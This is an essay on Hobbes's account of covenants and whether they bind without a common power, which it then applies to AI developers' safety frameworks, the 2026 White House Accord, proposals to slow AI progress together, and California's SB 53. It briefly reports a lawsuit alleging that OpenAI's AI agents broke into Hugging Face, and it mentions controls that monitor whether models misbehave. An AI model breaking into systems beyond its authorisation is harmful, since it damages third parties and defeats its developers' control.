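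Chapter 15 of *Leviathan* does not fit the view that Hobbes steadily refined his position. He wrote it after the note in *De Cive*, and he cites "the former chapter" for support, so he evidently thought the two chapters agreed. A. E. Taylor, in *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes*, regarded *Leviathan* as a rhetorical and in many ways popular polemic, and the two earlier works as calmer statements of the same doctrine. A reader who accepts this could discount the sweeping sentence in chapter 15 as rhetoric. But the new-cause rule is also in *Leviathan*, and it is not rhetorical. It seems most likely that Hobbes had refined the rule by 1647 but then, when he wrote about justice, argued as though the cruder version of 1640 still stood.

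The Latin edition does not settle whether covenants of mutual trust can be valid before there is a state. A suspicion that "intervenes" presumably arises between the promise and the performance, as the new-cause rule requires. But Hobbes also writes there that the first performer is uncertain whether the other side will perform in the state of nature, and certain in a commonwealth. That uncertainty is always present in the state of nature, so if it is enough to void a covenant, no covenant of mutual trust is valid there.

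### Whether general distrust is enough

On the strictest reading, every covenant of mutual trust in the state of nature is void from the start. Besides chapter 15, supporters of this reading can cite chapter 18, where Hobbes writes that covenants have no force to "oblige, contain, constrain, or protect" anyone except what the public sword gives them. They can also point out that Hobbes does not mention new signs in his argument about the first performer. He relies on the weakness of words and the lack of a coercive power, which are both permanent features of the state of nature.

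Green's Pomona College course notes, *Hobbes on the laws of nature*, give an example of how distrust could be built into a bargain. Fred promises to hand over his sword tomorrow in return for a thousand dollars today, but he believes that he will die without the sword. The buyer can work this out, so he has good reason to expect Fred to keep both the sword and the money, even if nobody has seen Fred do anything suspicious.

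Gregory Kavka's work suggests another argument for the strict reading. Kiesselbach reports that Kavka attributed to Hobbes's agents a principle of avoiding disaster, by which they should not rely on ordinary calculations of interest where a disaster is possible. Kavka used it to explain why nobody should risk cheating his allies. If the principle also applies to the party who performs first, a prince should keep his forts even if betrayal is very unlikely.

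Neither argument applies to every covenant. Being cheated out of a bucket is no disaster, as Green himself argues. The buyer of the sword also knew how Fred felt about it when he made the bargain, so the buyer would still be bound under the new-cause rule. If all covenants of mutual trust in the state of nature are already void, as the strict reading holds, there are none left for a new fear to void, so that rule has almost no application. The weak prince and the leagues also become very hard to explain.

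The strict reading does less damage to trade than one might expect. Kiesselbach notes that when the parties to a mutual promise perform at different times, it turns into a case where one party has already performed. Suppose Monday's promises bind nobody, but Ann brings the bucket anyway and Ben takes it. In effect, Ben has made an offer and Ann has accepted it by performing, so Ben is bound once he has the bucket. The strict reading does release Ann if she merely changes her mind on Tuesday, whereas the new-cause rule would hold her to her word.

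### Whether the covenant stands until a new sign

A more natural reading of chapter 14 is that a covenant of mutual trust is valid when the parties make it and stays valid until one of them has a new reason for fear. This reading takes the new-cause rule literally and fits both the weak prince and the leagues. It also explains why people in the state of nature make such agreements at all.

Chapter 15 raises one difficulty, and the case of a person who should never have agreed to a covenant raises another. Suppose a prince promises to pull down his forts when he is only 50 per cent confident that his neighbour will do the same, although he would need to be 99 per cent confident for the risk to be sensible. If nothing new happens after he promises, the new-cause rule seems to require him to keep his promise and ruin himself, but Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to defend his life.

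That right may solve the problem by making the prince's promise void from the beginning, without any new sign, because he had so much to lose and so little assurance. Ann's careless promise of a bucket would still bind her. On this view, some covenants are void from the start because they ask for a reckless surrender, while others are valid at first and become void when a new sign appears.

This would also explain why Hobbes, in chapter 15, calls covenants invalid wherever there is a fear of non-performance. If he was thinking of covenants of peace between enemies, where a mistake can be fatal, most of them would fail at the outset. But he did not draw this distinction himself, so it is a repair to his theory.

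### Valid in principle but seldom for long

Green suggests that Hobbes should have said that some covenants in the state of nature are valid, but not many. This suggestion is compatible with the view that a covenant stands until a new sign appears, and adds an estimate of how often such signs appear.

Hobbes needs covenants in the state of nature to be rare but not impossible. If people there could rely on one another's promises, they would have little reason to submit to a sovereign, but if no such promise could ever hold, it would be hard to see how they could agree to create one. In chapter 17, he argues that if a great multitude would observe justice with no common power over them, "we might as well suppose all mankind to do the same", and there would be no need for government. Green raises a similar worry about the reply to the Foole, which may show that people would keep their covenants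 without a state and so undermine the argument for having one.

The longer an agreement has to last, the more likely it is that one party will come to have good reason to distrust the other. Suppose the chance of this happening between Ann and Ben is 5 per cent in any month. A trade that takes two days will almost certainly be finished first. An alliance has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.95 to the power of 12) and less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting five years. If the monthly risk is 20 per cent, the alliance has only a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year. These figures are invented, but they fit Hobbes's remark that leagues are profitable "for the time they last", and they show how valid covenants could exist without giving anyone lasting security.

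The main evidence against this reading is the wording of chapter 15. Hobbes writes there that the cause of fear cannot be taken away in the state of nature, which is a stronger claim than that people seldom remove it. A defender can reply that the same passage concerns when "the names of just, and unjust can have place". Perhaps Ann can break a valid covenant in the state of nature, but nobody has the authority to declare that she has. In chapter 18, Hobbes says much the same of a people who accuse their sovereign of breaking a covenant with them. There is no judge to decide the question, so "it returns therefore to the sword again". This interpretation strains the chapter 15 passage, since Hobbes also writes plainly that nothing is unjust where there is no commonwealth. But the strict reading has more to explain away, namely the new-cause rule, the weak prince and the leagues.

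### Binding the will but not yet the act

Some of the conflict might disappear if a covenant could bind Ann to be willing to perform before it bound her to actually perform. Hobbes makes a similar distinction for the laws of nature. They always oblige *in foro interno*, in the inner court of conscience, requiring a person to sincerely want them to take effect. They oblige *in foro externo*, in outward action, only when it is safe to follow them, because someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But a person who breaks the laws despite having enough security that others will observe them is seeking war.

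One of the laws of nature is that people should perform their covenants, so we might say that Monday's agreement obliges Ann to keep the bucket ready and to hope that the trade can go ahead, but that she has no duty to deliver it until she has enough security. Hobbes would then be describing an obligation of the will in chapter 14, and denying in chapter 15 that there is yet an obligation to act. This reading has some moral appeal, because it condemns Ann if she spends Tuesday hoping for a rumour that will let her out of the bargain, even if a rumour comes and she is right to stay at home.

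It does not match chapter 14, however. Hobbes says there that a fear that did not stop someone from promising "ought not to be admitted as a hindrance of performing", and performing means bringing the bucket, not just wanting to bring it. Hobbes also applied the distinction to the laws of nature in general. The law about covenants requires people to perform valid ones, so it cannot show whether Ann's is valid. Kiesselbach doubts the distinction more broadly. He thinks that Hobbes's talk of an inner court, and of breaking the law in purpose while following it in action, does not fit the rest of the system, and he takes it as a sign that Hobbes was dissatisfied with his own account of why contracts bind. That may go too far, since an obligation that depends on safety fits well with a theory built on self-preservation. But the distinction is better evidence of what people owe one another without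 a valid covenant than of whether they have one.

### The covenant that founds the state

If no covenant of mutual trust is valid without a common power, it is hard to see how people could create a common power by covenant. In chapter 17, Hobbes says they do it as if everyone said to everyone else, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself to this man", on condition that the others do likewise. The sovereign promises nothing. Each subject relies on the others to obey in future, so the agreement looks like a covenant of mutual trust among many people, made before anyone can enforce it.

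One reply is that the covenant never lacks a common power, because as soon as people make it, there is a sovereign who can punish anyone who breaks it. Eggers quotes a passage from *The Elements of Law* that offers some support. In it, Hobbes concedes that a person cannot promise to have a particular will in future. The subject instead undertakes to resign his strength and means to the sovereign, who can then use everyone's strength to "frame the will of them all" by terror. Eggers concludes that the obligation really rests on the sovereign's ability to make people perform.

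But the sovereign has this ability only if enough people have already begun to obey. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) objects that a social contract is "just a bunch of promises" and does not explain how the sovereign gets the power to punish. The day after the vote, he has a title but only his own strength. If he orders Ann to help arrest Ben and she expects everyone else to stay at home, she has good reason to stay at home too.

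The reply can still work if people expect one another to obey, and a modest rise in their confidence can make a large difference. Suppose there are 100 people, including Ann, and the sovereign can punish her for refusing as long as at least 60 of the other 99 obey him. If she thinks each of them is independently 50 per cent likely to obey, he has only about a 2 per cent chance of enough support. If she thinks each is 70 per cent likely to obey, the chance rises to about 98 per cent, and she would be foolish to defy him.

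A founding covenant is therefore much less fragile than a disarmament pact, which a single cheat may ruin. If the agreement needed all 99 of the others to comply, and each were 99 per cent reliable, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of success. The state can tolerate some defectors because the rest can punish them. But the calculation assumes that people decide independently, and in practice fear spreads. If everyone hears on the first morning that the sovereign's guards have gone home, they may all stop obeying at once.

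A public vote could help create the confidence that the sovereign needs. In chapter 18, Hobbes holds that anyone who joins the assembly tacitly agrees to accept the majority's choice. Someone who rejects it remains in the condition of war, where the others may destroy him without injustice. Because people in the assembly can see how many others are present and how they vote, each person knows that most of the others have declared their support and that they outnumber anyone who refuses. This does not guarantee that they will obey later, but such information can persuade people in an assurance game to cooperate.

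Another reply is that authorising a sovereign exposes nobody to loss, so Hobbes's argument about the first performer does not apply. The formula is in the present tense and takes effect only if the others do the same. If Ann says "I authorise this man" and nobody follows her, she has given up nothing. If everyone follows her, they have all given up the same right. She also keeps the right to resist anyone who tries to kill her. On this view, speaking first is no riskier for her than speaking last.

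That seems right about saying the words of the covenant but not about performing it. A sovereign needs money, weapons and people willing to use them. If Ann hands over her sword on the first day and her neighbours keep theirs, she becomes easy prey. The sovereign might reduce the danger by starting with small demands that everyone can see the others meet, such as a night's guard duty, and asking for more as he becomes able to punish those who refuse. But someone would still have to stand guard on the first night, before he has that power.

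We could also drop the idea that the founders promise anything. David Hume's example of a convention was two men rowing a boat, who keep time because it suits them both, though neither has promised to. In the same way, people might start to obey a leader because they expect others to obey him, and go on obeying because it would be dangerous to stop. This avoids the paradox because there is no covenant to be made void.

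Convention is a plausible account of how some governments arise, but Hobbes could not adopt it without giving up conclusions he cared about. In chapter 17, he insists that the union of subjects in a state is "more than consent, or concord", and he contrasts people, who agree only by covenant, with bees and ants, which agree by nature. In chapter 18, he argues that subjects who depose their sovereign commit an injustice, because they break a covenant with one another and take away something they gave him. People who merely follow a convention break no promise when they switch to a more attractive leader, so a convention could explain why rebellion is usually unwise but not why it would wrong one's fellow subjects.

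Two other ways out rely on a power that already exists. Kiesselbach reports that A. P. Martinich takes Hobbes's laws of nature to be morally binding because God commands them. If God also punishes those who break their covenants, people have a common power over them before they have a king. But Hobbes thought that fear of God was too weak to keep people to their promises before civil society, and his argument about the first performer concerns whether Ann can count on Ben, not whether Ben will suffer in the next life for breaking his word.

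The other power is that of a conqueror, since Hobbes held that people can also found a state by submitting to someone who has defeated them. The victor spares the loser's life and leaves him at liberty, and the loser promises to obey. This covenant is valid even on the strict reading, because the victor has already given the loser a benefit and can force him to keep his promise. A strict reader could therefore hold that every real state began by conquest. That might be historically true, although conquerors need armies, and the first soldiers must have had some reason to trust their leader and one another. But the strict reading makes it impossible to found a state by mutual agreement, which Hobbes described as a real alternative.

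If covenants of mutual trust remain valid until a new sign appears, there is no paradox. The founding covenant is valid when people make it, and it needs to last only until the sovereign can enforce it. That may take days or weeks, much less time than most leagues need to last. The covenant could still fail, especially since people who have just created a sovereign will watch one another closely for signs of disloyalty. But that is a practical danger, and Hobbes had no reason to deny that attempts to found a state sometimes fail.

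### Locke's Swiss and Indian

The English philosopher John Locke thought that promises bind people whether or not they have a ruler. In section 14 of the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he imagines a Swiss and an Indian who agree to barter goods in the woods of America. Their agreement binds them even though they are entirely in a state of nature in relation to each other, because "truth and keeping of faith belongs to men, as men", and not as members of society.

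This objection to the strict reading has a good deal of force. If the Swiss promises to come back in the morning with a knife, then stays in bed because he has lost interest, most people would say he has treated the Indian badly. It would be odd to add that he did nothing wrong because they had no government in common. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) considers a similar conclusion, that nobody can wrong another person until they share a state, "hard to swallow".

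A strict Hobbesian can soften this conclusion. Even without a valid covenant, the laws of nature require the Swiss to seek peace where he can and not to show contempt for others. If he never intended to keep his promise, he has broken those laws, though he has taken nothing that the Indian had a special right to. In chapter 18, Hobbes similarly allows that a sovereign can commit iniquity against his subjects but not injustice. This gives the strict Hobbesian stronger grounds for condemning a deceitful promise than for condemning one that the Swiss made sincerely and then broke on a whim.

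If a covenant stands until a new sign gives one party reason to fear a trick, Hobbes can agree with Locke that the Swiss owes the Indian a knife. Laziness does not release him. But Locke bases the duty on what people owe one another as human beings, while Hobbes derives it from a rule of peace, which does not require the Swiss to walk into an ambush to keep his word.

Locke's example may also be easier for Hobbes to accommodate than Locke intended. Barter is often immediate, and if the Swiss and the Indian exchange the goods on the spot, neither has to trust the other. If they have to meet again, each could be risking more than the goods, because he will be alone in the woods with an armed stranger. Locke gave everyone in the state of nature a right to punish wrongdoers, but that right does not make the Swiss strong enough to punish the Indian. Locke admitted that people in this condition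 lack a known judge and often lack the power to carry out a just sentence, and he thought these were good reasons for setting up a government. A Hobbesian can accept that the bargain binds and still ask how the Swiss could know beforehand that it is safe to keep it.

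## What kind of promise an AI developer's safety pledge is

A safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, often make such pledges. They have written policies for themselves, signed joint documents with their rivals, and proposed slowing down if others do the same. Journalists tend to call all of these commitments. On Hobbes's principles, whether a pledge binds depends on whom the developer promised, what it received in return, whether anyone has already done their part, and whether anyone can compel performance.

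### Safety frameworks

Three of the leading AI developers publish safety frameworks. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what safeguards it will adopt if it finds them.

A framework is most obviously classified as a bare promise. The company tells the public what it will do in future and asks for nothing in exchange, as Ann does when she says "I will give you the bucket tomorrow". A company that often announced safeguards and seldom adopted them would deserve the name Doson, but it would do nobody an injustice in Hobbes's sense.

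A defender of the frameworks could reply that, for Hobbes, a person can renounce a right without naming a recipient or caring who benefits, and is then obliged not to use it. A developer that declares it will not release a model without certain safeguards might be renouncing its right to do so, for the benefit of anyone the model could have harmed. This reading explains why nobody in particular has to accept the pledge.

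However, renouncing a right means giving it up now, and a company that may rewrite its policy at will has kept the right. Under Hobbes's rule about release, Ben cannot excuse himself from delivering the barrel, because he owes it to Ann. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes used the same idea to show that a sovereign is not subject to laws he can repeal, since "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". We can apply this test to a developer by asking who would have to agree before it dropped a safeguard. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required its board to approve changes, in consultation with a trust that helps choose the directors. That may prevent hasty changes, but the board is part of the company. If no outsider has to consent, the company has not put itself under an obligation to outsiders.

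The test may be too strict if a company promises to announce its changes. Suppose Ben says, "I will bring the barrel on Friday unless I tell you by Thursday that I have changed my mind." He is still free to change his mind, but if Ann gives him the bucket on those terms, she has a right to be told by Thursday. A framework might similarly bind a developer to follow the current text and publish any revision. That would be useful to rivals and regulators, although a warning after the model's release would not help them much.

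### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks make safeguards depend on what other developers do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause for cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

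These clauses resemble Hobbes's second law of nature, which requires people to lay down their right only when others will do so too. They also resemble his rule about suspicion, because the developer may stop performing when it learns something new about a rival. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Hobbes's rule in that only an actual release triggers it, whereas for Hobbes a fear of what the other party will do is enough. Anthropic's clause is closer to Hobbes, since it also covered a rival who was about to pass the threshold. Under both clauses, the developer judges for itself whether the condition is met, as each party does in the state of nature.

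A clause like this does not turn a framework into a covenant of mutual trust, because the rival has promised nothing in return. Each developer writes its framework alone. OpenAI did not need Google's consent to adopt the clause and would not need it to remove the clause. At most, each policy is an offer that no rival has accepted.

The case is harder if several developers publish such clauses and can read one another's. Each then keeps its safeguards partly because the others keep theirs. This resembles an exchange, but it seems to be a convention like the one between Hume's two rowers, who row together without having promised anything. If one rower stops, the other has a reason to stop too, but no right to complain. The developers' arrangement might last for years and do a great deal of good, and any of them could still leave it without breaking its word to the others.

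In the third version of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. In Hobbes's terms, the first are bare promises, unless somebody has given something in return for them, and the second are an invitation to make a covenant.

### Whether anyone has already paid for the pledge

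A framework might also bind if people have already given the developer something because of its pledge, and the developer accepted what they gave. The developer would then be the second performer, like Ben after he has taken the bucket, and would owe what it promised.

Staff have the best claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how safety practices help the company recruit. He writes that it has recruited thousands of candidates and that many of them joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks these candidates to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. So Anthropic knows what these recruits are relying on and encourages them to say so.

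Hobbes's race is a better comparison for a safety pledge than the bucket trade. The man who offered a prize owed it to the winner because he had let the runners race. A researcher who turns down a better-paid job because a developer has promised not to release dangerous models is rather like one of the runners, since the developer let her act on its promise.

There are three difficulties with this argument. First, the researcher receives a salary, so the developer can say it has already paid for her work. Second, Amodei's sentence describes a reputation for a practice, which is different from a promise to continue it. Third, if the framework allows the company to revise it, she relied on a policy she knew could change. She might still complain if the company broke the policy while it was in force, or if it had described a particular safeguard as permanent. The argument works for some promises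 to some employees, but it cannot make a whole framework binding.

Where the argument works, the developer can be released from its promise only with the consent of those who relied on it. Its rivals, who gave nothing in return, would have no say. A rival could not complain if the staff agreed to drop the safeguard, but it would still benefit from knowing that they might refuse.

Customers have a weaker claim because they receive the product they pay for, and few could show that they bought it for a particular safeguard. A hospital that chose one model over another because of a published security standard would have a better case than a monthly subscriber.

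Governments may have given developers something more valuable by leaving them unregulated. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that the companies want this, and that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the US vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. If the government holds back because of the companies' pledges, it is performing its part and they owe it something.

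But a government that has held back from regulating can still legislate later, so, like the prince who has kept a permanent peace for thirty years, it has not finished its performance. If the companies have also kept their pledges so far, neither side owes the other anything for the past, and each depends on what the other does next. A developer would owe the government something only if it had benefited from months without regulation while failing to do what it had promised in return. Even then, someone would have to show that the government had held back in exchange for the pledge, and not because it disliked regulation anyway.

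### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use.

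The Accord calls for four layers of controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
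4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Whether the Accord is a promise depends partly on its wording. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the controls as required of companies. Mascellino reports that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish them. "Companies should have auditors" is an opinion about what is right, and someone could sincerely sign it without undertaking to do anything. But Mascellino also reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law. That makes the Accord a promise, although a vague one, since it is hard to say how much monitoring would count as performance.

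The companies may have made their pledge to one another. They signed the same page on the same day, took on the same duties and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Huang said developers were "moving together as one". The document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also suggests a mutual promise. If each company signed because the others did, the Accord is a covenant of mutual trust among six parties, and a reasonable suspicion could void it.

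The text quoted in the press gives more support to a different reading. The signatories write that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so each undertakes to look after its own models. No company promises to keep its auditors only as long as the others keep theirs, and the signatories' statement that they are committed even without legislation suggests that they are not waiting for others to act. On this reading, the Accord is six bare promises in one document. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, similarly describe it as a set of voluntary commitments.

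The second reading seems better, though not certain, because Hobbes allowed circumstances to count as signs of a person's will, and rivals who sign together at the White House may well expect something of one another. If the Accord is a covenant and Meta, say, never appoints an outside auditor, the other five have a complaint against Meta and perhaps an excuse for dropping their own auditors. If the Accord consists of separate promises, the others must keep theirs even if Meta fails to.

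The companies might also have promised the president, who signed the document himself, but they had no contract with him to be left alone in exchange. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*," but the Accord leaves room for future laws or regulations, so the president did not give up the right to regulate. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) explains that the order he signed that day was separate from the Accord and dealt with what federal agencies should call the technology. The companies may have hoped that he would leave them alone, as someone who gives a gift may hope for friendship.

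Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Hobbes recognized such obligations, which bind in conscience even when it is not safe to act on them. The Accord is unusual because a common power was present. The president leads a government that could compel all six companies, but he told them to police themselves. Hobbes's sovereign helps whoever performs first by making the others afraid to break their promises, which a sovereign who only witnesses the promise does not do.

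Several signatories saw the Accord as unfinished. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu takes this to mean that he considered the job done. The dispute is partly about whether the government will ever add what Hobbes called the sword, the power to enforce the agreement.

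Later documents have more signatories and less definite terms, at least in their main statements. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, which Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere also support. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) begins with a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building AI that is safe and widely available. A person can have a responsibility without promising anything, and nobody could tell from these opening words whether a signatory had performed. In December, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles III. *UK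 secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that the principles commit developers to a human-centred approach. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a company had taken such an approach, so one signatory could not easily accuse another of default.

### Proposals to slow down together

A developer's promise to slow down is the safety pledge most likely to depend on promises by other developers. Controls and audits may cost a developer money, but it could lose its position by slowing down.

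In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. Hobbes would have recognized the situation they described, in which each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories wrote, "We request that the U.S. government support an international effort" to develop those tools, but they did not promise to slow anything themselves.

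Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed the letter, but their signatures do not necessarily bind their companies. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes held that an agent's covenant binds the person he represents only as far as he has authority to make it, and the comments printed with the letter are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. The letter can still reduce second-order suspicion, the fear of what others will do because they are afraid. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, who also signed, hoped that it would help to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. If everyone in an assurance game learns that the others would prefer to slow down, they have taken a step towards an agreement.

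*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a plan in three steps, which have different places in Hobbes's scheme. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this step immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

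The first step is a bare promise by Anthropic, since it did not depend on anyone else doing the same. The second is at most an offer of a covenant of mutual trust. It may not even be an offer, because an offer has to be definite enough for someone to accept. If Ann says "Let us trade some of our things one day" and Ben answers "Good idea", neither has promised anything. Amodei did not name a rate of progress or a date on which Anthropic would slow down if others agreed.

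His rivals' replies were just as open-ended. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these replies contains a vow, although Berkowitz describes that Saturday as the day when industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves". A person can agree that the frontier needs pacing, or that the princes ought to pull down their forts, without saying what he will do. According to the article, the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" means.

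Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, questions whether the offer is fair. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Hobbes's second law asks people to be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. A limit on everyone's speed gives each company the same liberty, but it may also keep them in their current order. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals mainly to a company that has an advantage. The proposal may still be sincere, but a company further behind might reasonably want something more in exchange.

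A second essay, in November, outlined legislation with five elements, including limits on speed to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards these principles, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Hobbes would have read "hope" as a sign that the speaker is still deliberating. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition of this promise, which sounds like the firmest in either essay, is the company's own belief. An outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken the promise, because no outsider could show that the company's belief had changed.

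A proposal would be closer to a real offer if the parties could check compliance with it. Suppose OpenAI proposed that no developer let its models exceed a certain score on some test of ability until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's rivals could accept or refuse, and anyone who ran the test could tell whether a developer had kept its word. But the offer would still be conditional on the rivals' agreement, so until they accepted it, OpenAI would do no wrong by training a model that exceeded its own proposed limit.

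The value of a covenant among the US-based developers could also depend on someone who is not a party to it. When Ann transfers her bucket to Ben, Carol can still take it. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem when he writes that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, since otherwise those projects would pull ahead.

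This limits what the agreement could achieve. Suppose that American developers would reach some dangerous level of ability in *T* months at full speed, and that their nearest Chinese rival would reach it *L* months later. If the Americans slow to a fraction *s* of their full speed, they take *T*/*s* months and gain *T*(1/*s* − 1) months for safety work. To avoid being overtaken, they must take no more than *T* + *L* months, so they can gain at most *L* months. With *T* = 12 and *L* = 6, they could slow to two thirds of full speed at most. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. American companies could not gain that much time without China's cooperation unless their lead is, or becomes, at least that long. A shorter delay might still be worth having, and an American developer might prefer losing the lead to losing control of its own models. But the covenant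 would still be subject to the fear of being overtaken by a Chinese rival, which none of its parties had caused.

### When a developer goes first

A developer could also slow down without waiting for an agreement. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to do this, writing that otherwise their proposals would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that favour them). Hobbes would have rejected this inference. He held that nobody has a reason to lay down his right if others will not, so a person who refuses to disarm alone may still sincerely want everyone to disarm.

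Whether a developer that slows down alone is a first performer or a giver depends on what its rivals had agreed to beforehand. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to delay their next models, with Anthropic to go first, then Anthropic's delay would oblige OpenAI to follow. If nobody had promised anything, Anthropic's delay would be a free gift to its rivals and the public. Its rivals might owe it gratitude, but they would not be obliged to delay their own models.

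The embedded evaluators are a real case of one developer going ahead. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It looks as though Anthropic promised first, OpenAI promised in return, and Anthropic then performed, which would make OpenAI the second performer, obliged to do its part.

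But Anthropic had committed itself before Altman replied, and it did not ask for a reply. Whatever it owed, if anything, it would have owed even if he had said nothing. It was therefore not offering its evaluators in exchange for OpenAI's. Anthropic's pledge is better classified as a gift made in the hope that others would imitate it, and Altman's reply as a bare promise. Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" supports this, because he expects good practices to spread through competition for staff and customers, not because other companies owe Anthropic anything in return.

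The alternative is still plausible enough to matter. Suppose that Anthropic would have given its evaluators much less access if Altman had refused, and that OpenAI knew this. OpenAI would then have watched Anthropic hand something over in reliance on OpenAI's word, as Ben watched Ann. The public statements do not show that this happened, but they do show how easily a developer could arrange it, by telling a named rival, "We will do this in March if you promise to do it in June." If the rival accepted, it could not say after March that it had promised nothing.

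The confidence threshold applies to a giver as well as to a first performer. If a developer gains 10 when the others follow and loses 40 when they do not, it needs to be more than 80 per cent confident that they will follow before slowing down. If the benefit requires all three of its main rivals to follow, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to, the chance that all three do is about 73 per cent, which is too low. A covenant with its rivals might raise these probabilities, and probably by more than praise for an essay would, because people keep their word more often than their incentives alone would suggest.

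### Laws that could compel performance

So far, these pledges look like bare promises and unaccepted offers. A law could make some of them binding anyway, and several laws now apply to developers. The table shows what each law could compel developers to do and which rivals it would not cover.

| Law | What it can compel | Rivals it largely misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Following a published framework and publishing changes to it | Foreign developers with no business in California |
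| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing serious risks, and reporting serious incidents | Developers that do not offer their models in the EU |
| American contract law | Keeping a promise that someone bargained for or, in some cases, relied on | Foreign developers with no assets an American court can reach |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law changes what kind of promise a framework is more than anything the companies have written. A developer that promised a safeguard to nobody in particular, in exchange for nothing, now has to provide it because the state can punish the developer for failing to do so.

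However, the law leaves the company largely free to decide what to promise. A developer can change its framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the earlier example, SB 53 would require Ben either to bring the barrel or to announce that he has changed his mind, and it would let him make the announcement late. A framework under this law therefore passes part of the release test, because the company cannot secretly excuse itself from the current text, though it can still replace that text.

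Private plaintiffs have also filed a class action in San Francisco over an attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that the break-in violated a computer fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI is not excused from liability by its agents' autonomy. A case like this could give every developer in California a reason to keep its models under control. But it is about harm to others, and a court could find OpenAI liable without deciding whether it owed it to Anthropic or Google to keep any pledge.

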